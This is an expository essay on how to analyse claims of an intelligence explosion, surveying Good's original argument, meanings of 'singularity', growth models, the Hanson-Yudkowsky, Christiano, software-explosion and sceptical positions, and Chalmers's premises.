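# Methodological standards for analysing rapid growth in machine intelligence

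## What claims of rapid growth in machine intelligence say

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress becomes far faster than before. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought that machines able to design machines would start a feedback loop, because each better machine would also be a better designer. Popular writing often calls the result "the singularity", a word with several other meanings, some of which conflict. For decades, mostly philosophers, futurists and novelists wrote about the subject. Economists and AI researchers now build mathematical models of it, and AI companies have begun to report how much of their own research their systems do.

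### The original argument

Good (1962) had already described the idea as a series of machines. In his account, engineers first build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. For a small percentage more, they build one with that of a baby Newton. They educate this third machine, teach it how it is constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, he wrote, science would develop explosively.

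The 1965 version is more abstract, and later writers nearly always start from it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Set out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
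3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including better ones than itself, if people built it.
4. Its successors would be better designers still, and could do the same again.
5. So machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition and his remark about design are hard to dispute. His conclusion depends almost entirely on the repetition, which he left implicit. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it out as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on. But Good gave no figure for how much better each machine is than its maker, or for how long it takes to build. Suppose the first successor gains one unit of ability over its parent, the next gains half a unit, the next a quarter, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is then better than the one before, but the total gain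 never exceeds two units. An explosion therefore follows only with a further assumption about the size of the steps, although Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow.

Good also called the machine the last invention people need ever make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". (Some later quotations stop just before the condition.)

Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build its own successor. Ord applies the term very broadly. His usage includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, systems that rewrite their own files and systems that build entirely new ones, and attempts that stall. News reports, such as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, tend to reserve the term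 for AI that builds more powerful versions of itself without human intervention. One person can therefore say that recursive self-improvement has begun while another denies it, and both can be right. The broad meaning is more useful for analysis because it lets analysts measure how much of the work AI does and how much faster the work goes as a result, instead of arguing over whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

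### Four meanings of "singularity"

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in history. He seems to have meant that ordinary technological progress would become too fast for human affairs to continue as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the word to minds greater than human in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He meant a limit on prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His evidence came partly from fellow novelists, who had once set their grandest inventions millions of years ahead and now felt "an opaque wall across the future" quite close.

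In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that progress accelerates because people use each generation of technology to make the next. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He used "singularity" to mean the period when the curve of progress looks almost vertical to the people living through it. He thought people could already make meaningful statements about life after that period.

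Good's feedback loop is a claim about causes. It can hold even if past growth did not follow a smooth curve and no one can foresee the outcome.

Mathematicians use "singularity" in a different sense, for a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. The expression 4/(4 − t) has one at t = 4. This is a property of the equation, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to follow the equation to infinity. If a model of AI progress has a singularity at some date, something outside the model must begin to determine progress before then.

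In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, complained about people who conflate accelerating change, the limit on prediction and the feedback loop. He argued that these ideas support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, someone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is claiming to foresee what greater minds will do, which the strong version of Vinge's view rules out. They are also assuming that progress will keep to its human pace after machines take over the research, while the feedback loop implies that it will not.

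Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers and found that the time it took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to about one year by 2001. This supports the claim that change in computing is accelerating, but gives little support to the claim that machines can sustain the acceleration by themselves, since people directed the research throughout.

### Kinds of growth

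Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor each year, although writers on machine intelligence often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". Linear growth adds the same amount each year. In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that reaches a mathematical singularity at a definite date.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example of hyperbolic growth in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose AI programs do all the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. The programs now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so in this model the speed passes every finite number by the end of the fourth year.

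The bottom row of the table follows this example. The other rows also start at 1 and double in the first two years.

| Growth | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Super-exponential, no singularity | 1 | 2 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite | – | – |

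In the super-exponential row, the level doubles over the first two years, then grows by factors of 4, 8 and 16 over the next three two-year periods. By year 8 it is 1,024 times its starting level, and it remains finite in every later year. At year 3 it is 3.7, compared with 4 in the hyperbolic row. That difference is smaller than any realistic measurement error, but by year 4 the two rows are completely different.

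Many models of an intelligence explosion start from a single equation, dA/dt = kAᵖ, where A is the level of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and p, the growth exponent, sets how strongly present ability feeds into further progress. With p = 0 growth is linear, with p = 1 it is exponential, and with any p above 1 it is hyperbolic (the bottom row has p = 2 and k = ¼). No value of p produces the super-exponential row, so an analyst who considers only this equation will read a singularity into any series whose growth rate keeps rising. Ord's counterexample is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued, it would climb faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. Ord proves that reaching infinity requires the time for each trip round the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. Kurzweil, the best-known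 advocate of the singularity, also forecast growth that stays finite, rather than a singularity in the mathematical sense. He described "double" exponential growth and wrote that growth rates would "remain finite".

Plain exponential growth can also look like an explosion, even though its growth rate is constant. Kurzweil tells the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after it. Halfway across the board he has about 4 billion grains, one large field's worth. By the end he has 18 million trillion, which would require rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth.

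An intelligence explosion also does not need a rising rate. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the multiple then stayed at ten, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. The curve would keep its shape, but most of the dangers of sudden change would still be present.

### Four questions that people run together

Claims of rapid growth in machine intelligence can be divided into four questions: whether machines will pass human ability, when they will do so, how fast growth will then be, and where it will stop. Vinge opened his essay by predicting that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards, which answers the first three. A reader can accept one of those answers without accepting the others.

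Vinge took seriously the possibility that machines would never "wake up". Roger Penrose and John Searle had argued against machine minds on principle. Some researchers also suspected that single neurons compute far more than most assumed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If machines never woke up, he thought, progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s.

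Enthusiasts had been promising superhuman machines for thirty years. To avoid making another prediction whose date could keep moving back, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but its accuracy has little bearing on his main argument, which concerns what happens once such a machine exists.

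Arguments over "takeoff" are about how long AI will take to go from roughly human-level to far more capable. Either a fast or a slow takeoff can come early or late. One person may expect human-level AI next year and slow progress after that, while another expects it in 2060 and far more capable AI within weeks.

People discuss the stopping point least. Ord notes that people tacitly assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and he lists several lower limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible program. Training data lack much of what people know but never put into words. The first self-improving system may have flaws that stall its progress early. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. Very rapid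 growth could therefore end at a modest level of intelligence, so evidence of its speed is little guide to where it would stop.

### Three feedback loops

The answers also depend on which part of AI development creates a feedback loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor firms, and the better chips run more and better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, including mining the materials and building and running the plants.

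Only the chip production loop needs new factories, and it also needs robots. Better chip technology can be used in existing plants, but they have to adopt it and then make enough new chips to matter. Better software needs neither new factories nor changes to existing ones. The delays differ as a result. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the main delay in software is about three months, the time it takes to train a leading model, and that adjustments after training take much less. Chip technology takes many months to feed back, since replacing the world's stock of AI chips might take about a year of output. Building a new chip factory takes years.

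They expect companies to automate the loops in the same order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies hold the data on how their own staff do it. Chip engineers learn much of their skill through apprenticeship outside those companies, and they test their ideas in physical experiments. Automating chip production would require advanced robotics, which has progressed slowly.

The loop that starts first need not be the one that goes furthest. Davidson and colleagues estimate how far each loop could raise "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software, before reaching physical limits. Their figures are a factor of about ten trillion from software, a further million from chip technology and a further hundred thousand from chip production, with another billion if industry captured all the sun's energy from space. These are loose estimates of distant limits,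 and they do not show that any loop would reach them. They do show why the failure of one loop would not rule out an acceleration. If better software alone were too weak to sustain one (a software intelligence explosion), software and chip technology together might still do so, or all three loops combined, though more slowly and with far more of the world's industry involved.

The software loop is already partly running, which makes the subject pressing in late 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic told investors its model Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code that month and helped with experiments, training data and evaluations, though the company did not define a "contribution". Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous fall, according to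 EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Code is only part of research, and Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that people still direct the development of new models there, even if AI already speeds it up. But Anthropic has warned in a filing, described in Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), that it may soon reach its own threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated, and that its measurements arrive so late that a sharp acceleration could be over before the company detects it.

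## The main positions on the singularity and fast takeoff

A company that hands most of its coding to AI can see its research speed up a lot, a little or hardly at all. Forecasters who accept the same reports from Anthropic and Google therefore still make different predictions, mainly because they disagree about how much further progress each improvement in AI will produce. They also disagree about whether that progress would happen in one project, in a few companies or across the whole economy.

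Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to lay out the range of views. A nuclear chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to (not the constant k in the growth equation above). The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew the difference because he understood uranium, and he could not have learned it from a graph of past neutron levels.

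In AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky calls a value below 1 a "fizzle", a value slightly above 1 "combustion", and a value far above 1 with short delays an "explosion". Most sceptics expect something like a fizzle, the economist Robin Hanson expects something like combustion, and Yudkowsky expects an explosion.

### Kurzweil's long-run trends

Kurzweil trusts trends that have held for decades, above all the one for computing speed per dollar. Yudkowsky once asked him about a chart on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all along the same trend. He questioned whether minds a billion times as powerful would improve computers only at the human pace. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep the trend going. He seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips would rise as fast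 as their designers' intelligence, but the chart gives no reason to expect the two to match. Yudkowsky stresses that Kurzweil was answering on the spot.

A trend also doesn't show where it will stop. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives an extreme example. Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400% in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would equal world output in early 2028. Kurzweil's curves deserve far more trust because they cover a century rather than half a year, but long trends also break. Single-processor speed stopped following its trend in 2004, while the number of transistors on a chip kept rising.

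Computing per dollar would have to stall for many years, not a few months, to count against Kurzweil. The rent for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, after a decade in which computing had become about 30% cheaper each year. Wiblin attributes the rise to demand growing faster than supply, which has little to do with how fast chip technology improves.

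### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998) also starts from history, but he looks at the whole economy over two million years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* models world output as a series of periods, each with its own steady exponential growth. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 909 years, and the industrial economy will double every 6.3 years once it has fully replaced what came before. Each economy grew more than a hundred times faster than the last. If there is another jump of the same size, the world economy will double about every two weeks.

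Robin Hanson thinks the most likely cause of much faster economic growth is the emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, from 2008, he argued that most inventions improve only a small part of the economy, so even spectacular ones barely change overall growth. Wages, however, make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that could do human work, even if they were no smarter than people, would let companies copy workers instead of raising and training them, and the cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing.

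Hanson expects change to spread through the whole economy, with no single project far ahead. Calling this view "gradual" is misleading if it suggests slowness, because an economy that doubles every month would be startling to live in.

His sum of four exponentials misses the historical series by 1.8% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. But he could adjust eight numbers to fit his curve, while a simple hyperbola has only two or three. His forecasts also depend heavily on which version of the model is used. His preferred version gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the four-exponential version, which fits almost as well, gives anything from 18 days to four years. The Spectrum article also miscalculates its forecast. It starts from a doubling time of 15 years and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, and arrives at a doubling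 time of between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

In another version of the abstract, Hanson wrote that the history only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he said that the magazine's opening was bolder than his last draft. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history can also show one continuous acceleration instead of separate modes, in which case there is no "next mode" whose speed anyone could estimate. The clearest evidence against Hanson's view would be a single project that pulled far ahead of everyone else before the wider economy had sped up at all.

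### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a very fast takeoff, or "foom", on their shared blog in late 2008. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about the chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson put that chance below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

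Yudkowsky argued that an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own intelligence by rewriting its code. Natural selection produced the human brain, and human brains then produced science and tools, but scientists could not use their discoveries to redesign their own brains. He compared the AI's self-improvement to reinvesting the interest from a bond, which gives compound growth, rather than spending it and receiving the same payment each year.

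Yudkowsky conceded that the self-improvement loop might achieve nothing. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, can speed itself up once but then has no further improvements to make. EURISKO, an early AI program by Doug Lenat, rewrote its own rules for discovering rules but eventually found no more useful changes. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would either stall in this way or improve very quickly, because progress would seem gradual to people only if diminishing returns fell within a narrow range. His main evidence that it could improve very quickly was human evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of a typical primate of our size, and their layout resembles that of a chimpanzee's brain, yet only humans developed technology.

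Hanson saw nothing new in tools that improve tools. He imagined a company called UberTool that planned to keep improving its own tools in secret until it could take over most industries, and he asked what would persuade an investor that the plan could work. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding a few years later without displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, even when the founder's big idea is right. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better tools did little to improve the minds that designed them.

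Hanson and Yudkowsky argued partly about a claim that Yudkowsky did not quite hold. Hanson took him to mean that an AI would grow by more than twenty factors of ten in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that he expected it to take some years of work to reach the critical point, after which the AI would grow by two to six factors of ten before it could build nanotechnology. A two-year takeoff would still have been fast enough for his argument.

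Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more deeply about method. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that economists had already tested on many cases with good data, and he thought the distant future was the worst subject on which to try out new ones. Yudkowsky objected that this whole literature treats the brain as a sealed box that never gets bigger, faster or better designed, an assumption that AI would break.

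Later events have counted against both of their views. Hanson predicted that broad ability would come mainly from vast amounts of knowledge and computing power, with new architectures adding little. That fits Wiblin's account of late 2025, in which coding agents suddenly became useful because companies had used more data and computing power, without the architectural breakthroughs that critics had called essential. But Hanson also expected brain emulations to arrive first, and today's leading systems are neural networks not copied from a brain.

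Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. The industry has instead relied heavily on scale and will spend roughly $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, though he did later list "an unprecedented amount of computing power" as one possible trigger. A more serious problem for his view is that recent progress resembles a scenario he thought his analysis ruled out, in which programmers push an AI from roughly human level to mildly superhuman and it keeps improving smoothly. AI systems now solve mathematical problems that defeated experts, people still direct their development, and progress has been fast but regular enough to plot. His defenders can fairly reply that these systems remain too uneven to count as human-level, but that reply becomes weaker with each new model that improves smoothly.

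### The Lucas critique and Hanson's reply

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky restated the dispute over method in economists' terms. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation, economists noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. When the Federal Reserve began to accept more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relationship shifted. In 1976, Robert Lucas concluded more generally that a regularity can fail when its causes change, so a forecaster needs a model of the causes.

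Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's Law, which human engineers produced while thinking at a constant speed. If the engineers' minds ran a million times faster, a year of thought would take 31 seconds, and it would be odd to insist that they still needed eighteen months to double the number of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky concludes only that chips would improve faster than before. He does not literally believe the naive alternative, in which the doubling times keep halving, as in Solomonoff's example, and speed becomes infinite after three years.

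Yudkowsky considers whether chips could become harder to improve just fast enough to cancel AI's advantage. He answers that if difficulty rose that steeply, human engineers should have made only slow progress in the past, unless the difficulty happened to jump just when AI took over. This is his best argument, but it depends on how much faster computing power grew than research spending. Intel's past progress required exponentially growing research budgets, so the record shows what a growing workforce achieved, not a constant one. Yudkowsky notes that computing power still doubled faster than spending did, but he did not try to estimate how much faster.

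Experiments also support Hanson's approach. People predict better when they ask how long similar projects took (the "outside view") than when they imagine the details of their own. Yudkowsky accepts this for projects that closely resemble earlier ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping. But he complains that everyone picks a different comparison for AI, which he calls "reference class tennis". Kurzweil picks Moore's Law, Hanson picks farming and industry, and one online commenter picked beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true.

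Hanson had already answered that complaint in February 2013. He claimed only that past transitions provide a weak starting estimate, not that they reveal a hidden law. He argued that dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, but the overall rate has jumped only three times. One more factor, such as an AI's ability to redesign itself, will therefore probably not cause a jump unless growth theory gives some reason to think it special. In a draft of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky accused him of neglecting faster and better minds. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean he considers it negligible, since every model leaves out something important.

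The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust the old growth rate, but we can't use it to estimate the new one. Yudkowsky admitted that his own model made "only vague qualitative predictions". Hanson offers numbers, but he bases them on three events. Yudkowsky's proposed remedy is still good advice. He suggested that each side write down the returns on research it assumes and state which historical facts would refute those assumptions.

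Hanson has since added evidence about how unevenly innovation arrives. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that academic progress, measured by citations, does not come in big lumps in any field. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) adds that three kinds of advance are each quite rare: very lumpy ones, broadly useful ones, and ones that a single project keeps secret for long. A reader objected that the first two probably go together, since an AI able to improve itself would produce both. If so, the combination is less rare than it would be if the two were independent. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* still considers the speed of self-improving software a "huge crux" and rejects Hanson's comparison of AI with large organisations, which people mostly keep under control.

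### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered a position between the two in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even in this slow takeoff, output would grow by about 19% a year over those four years, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long.

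His main reason is that before anyone builds an AI able to transform the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be making money from it. Investors then put in much more money and many companies compete, which leaves no large improvement for anyone to stumble on. He explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees in the same way. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a large gain was available once conditions changed. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can.

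According to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of more than $50 billion a year by mid-2026, and their combined revenue was growing at an annualised 700%. Such early revenue is what one would expect from Christiano's argument, but not from the story of an unnoticed project in a basement. It is still small, however, in a world economy of more than $100 trillion. Christiano will have been wrong if world output doubles in one year without first doubling over four years, but that result would come too late to be of much use. The test also assumes that companies sell their best systems, when they might keep them for their own research.

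### The software-explosion view

Like Yudkowsky, Davidson and colleagues are interested in mechanism, but they describe it with the equations of growth economics. They think better software alone might sustain an acceleration, since the software loop has the shortest delays. The acceleration could be continuous, as Christiano expects, and still happen mostly inside a few companies with large stocks of chips.

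People who think a software intelligence explosion is plausible prefer evidence about the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Good evidence that r is well below 1 would undermine their case, as would a period in which AI did most of the research but software improved no faster than before.

The company figures that seem to support this view measure code output rather than progress. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but it adds that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and is "not inevitable". Wiblin points out that coding takes up a shrinking share of staff time as AI takes it over, so eight times the code can mean much less than eight times the progress.

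Supporters also disagree about what the process looks like. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes many specialised tools that each automate part of research, rather than one system that rewrites itself. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* includes a milder scenario in which capabilities accelerate dramatically and most of the public hardly notices.

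### The sceptics

Sceptics reject different steps of the argument for a singularity. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the premises of the argument that David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom defended, and the technologist Ramez Naam estimated that designing greater intelligence gets harder too quickly for self-improvement to produce runaway growth.

Yudkowsky sets out the mathematical case for a fizzle, although he rejects it. It assumes that performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested, so each additional point of performance takes ten times as much work as the last. A million units of work give a performance of 6. If the AI contributes those 6 units as extra work, performance rises to about 6.000003, and the next round adds practically nothing.

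The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* makes a related complaint about economists' models. Once AI replaces all labour in these models, output depends only on things the economy can accumulate, such as machines. If the exponent on these inputs is slightly below 1, growth eventually slows, and if it is slightly above 1, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite. Nobody has measured the exponent precisely enough to tell which case applies, which is as good a reason to distrust a confident forecast of no explosion as a confident forecast of one.

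Many sceptics expect AI to become very capable and dispute only how quickly it will change the world. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that companies must build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulators before a new capability has much economic effect. They prefer evidence from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies and from current economic data. In May 2026 they discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who had found ordinary economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI.

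Those data provide little evidence about an intelligence explosion inside AI companies, where developers already know the models well and face few of the usual obstacles to adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adapt, so their argument about misuse relies on strengthening society's defences rather than on slow adoption. If AI replaced workers across many industries within a year or two of gaining a new capability, that would be strong evidence against their view of the economy. They are also open to evidence about capabilities. While criticising Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, they accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

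### Can new data settle the dispute?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts together in July 2025 to discuss the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that those with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important tasks. The participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind:

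- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the research, which goes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times faster. Human involvement falls towards zero.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over the research in the same way, but each improvement buys too little further progress, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some activities, while those it cannot do hold back the rest. If people still do a tenth of the work at the old pace, the whole can never go more than ten times faster.
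- **Expanding pie:** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away awkward results. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side saw a lack of general intelligence and the other saw poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, one side sees a feedback loop starting, and the other replies that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check.

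Later events partly support their pessimism. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying new ones, he said they were transforming his profession. His reversal shows that evidence can change minds. But the argument continued in a different form, and Wiblin now lists the gap between neatly specified and messy real-world tasks as one of the four main questions dividing optimists from sceptics.

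Companies could distinguish the four models by measuring both the overall pace of research and how much of it still needs people. A fast pace points to the explosion if research needs ever fewer people, and to the expanding pie if people are still busy. A pace that levels off points to the fizzle if few people are needed, and to Amdahl's law if people spend their time on whatever AI cannot do. The share of code that AI writes does not distinguish the models, since it could exceed 90% in all four.

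The decisive data may come late. Toner and colleagues expect little evidence on the hardest parts of research, such as choosing its direction, until shortly before full automation, and they knew of no benchmarks for those parts. Companies also hold most of the relevant information and publish only some of it. Toner and colleagues still recommend collecting more. Import AI (2026) describes a proposal by researchers at GovAI and the University of Oxford for 14 measures of how far AI companies have automated their research and how well they oversee it.

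| Position | Speed | Where growth happens | Evidence relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Fast but smooth, along existing trends | Across many technologies | Long-run curves, especially computing per dollar |
| Yudkowsky | Anywhere from seconds to years once self-improvement sustains itself | One project | Mechanism and the evolution of the human brain |
| Hanson | World economy doubles in weeks or months after a transition | Whole economy | Past growth episodes and studies of innovation |
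| Christiano | A four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling | Many competing companies, then the whole economy | Economic incentives and the usual step-by-step progress of technology |
| Davidson and colleagues | Accelerating, if returns to software research are high enough | A few AI companies at first | Measured returns to research |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Slow economic change, at the pace of adoption | Many organisations, each adapting separately | Earlier general-purpose technologies and current economic data |

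## Writing the argument as premises that can be tested

Optimists and sceptics can both explain away awkward results, partly because neither side has said which step of the argument each result bears on. If the argument is written as numbered premises, a critic has to pick a premise to deny, and a defender has to say what would make that premise false.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers did this for Good's argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts by defining three levels of ability. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

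1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He deliberately chose periods much longer than most advocates expected. But nobody alive today could see a premise fail if it allows centuries. Testing the argument requires shorter periods, which make the premises less likely to be true.

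Chalmers also attaches "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on AI research, or an AI's decision not to build a successor. After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers would not define his three levels and had hedged every premise.

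Chalmers's written article mostly answers him. It defines the levels and limits what counts as a defeater. If better machines turn out to be too hard to design, AI+ never had the ability to design them, so premise 3 is false. But Chalmers admits that resource shortages could count either as defeaters or as a lack of ability. A defender could call a chip shortage a defeater and keep the argument intact whatever happened, so an analyst should decide how to count such shortages before they occur.

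Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers should eventually produce it too. He also argues that the brain is a machine, which people could in principle copy in software.

Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers thinks AI+ will follow if they use an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people cannot easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, which companies used to build today's leading systems, is extendible because they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

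The definitions fit today's systems less well, because these systems beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. As a result, there may be no single date on which AI becomes AI+.

### From better designers to proportionately better designs

Premise 3 states the repetition that Good left implicit. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the best machine it can design must be at least 10% more intelligent than the best its maker could design. The next machine is at least 10% more intelligent again, and the machines eventually exceed any given level of intelligence.

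Chalmers himself suggests that the most promising way to resist the thesis is to argue that gains shrink with each generation. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The first row of the table follows that example from a starting level of 100. In the second row the gains shrink more slowly, from 10% to a half, a third and then a quarter of that. In the last row they stay at 10%.

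| Gain per generation | Start | First | Second | Third | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | 100 | 110 | 115.5 | 118.4 | Never passes 121.4 |
| 10% divided by the generation number | 100 | 110 | 115.5 | 119.4 | No limit, but takes about 620 generations to double |
| Stays at 10% | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | A hundredfold increase after 49 generations |

If each gain is half the previous one, every machine improves on its maker, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however long the series runs. If the gains shrink more slowly, the total has no limit, but a single doubling takes 620 generations, which is too slow to call an explosion. After three generations the two series differ by less than 1%. A short record of successful self-improvement is therefore weak evidence for premise 3, even if every improvement in it is real.

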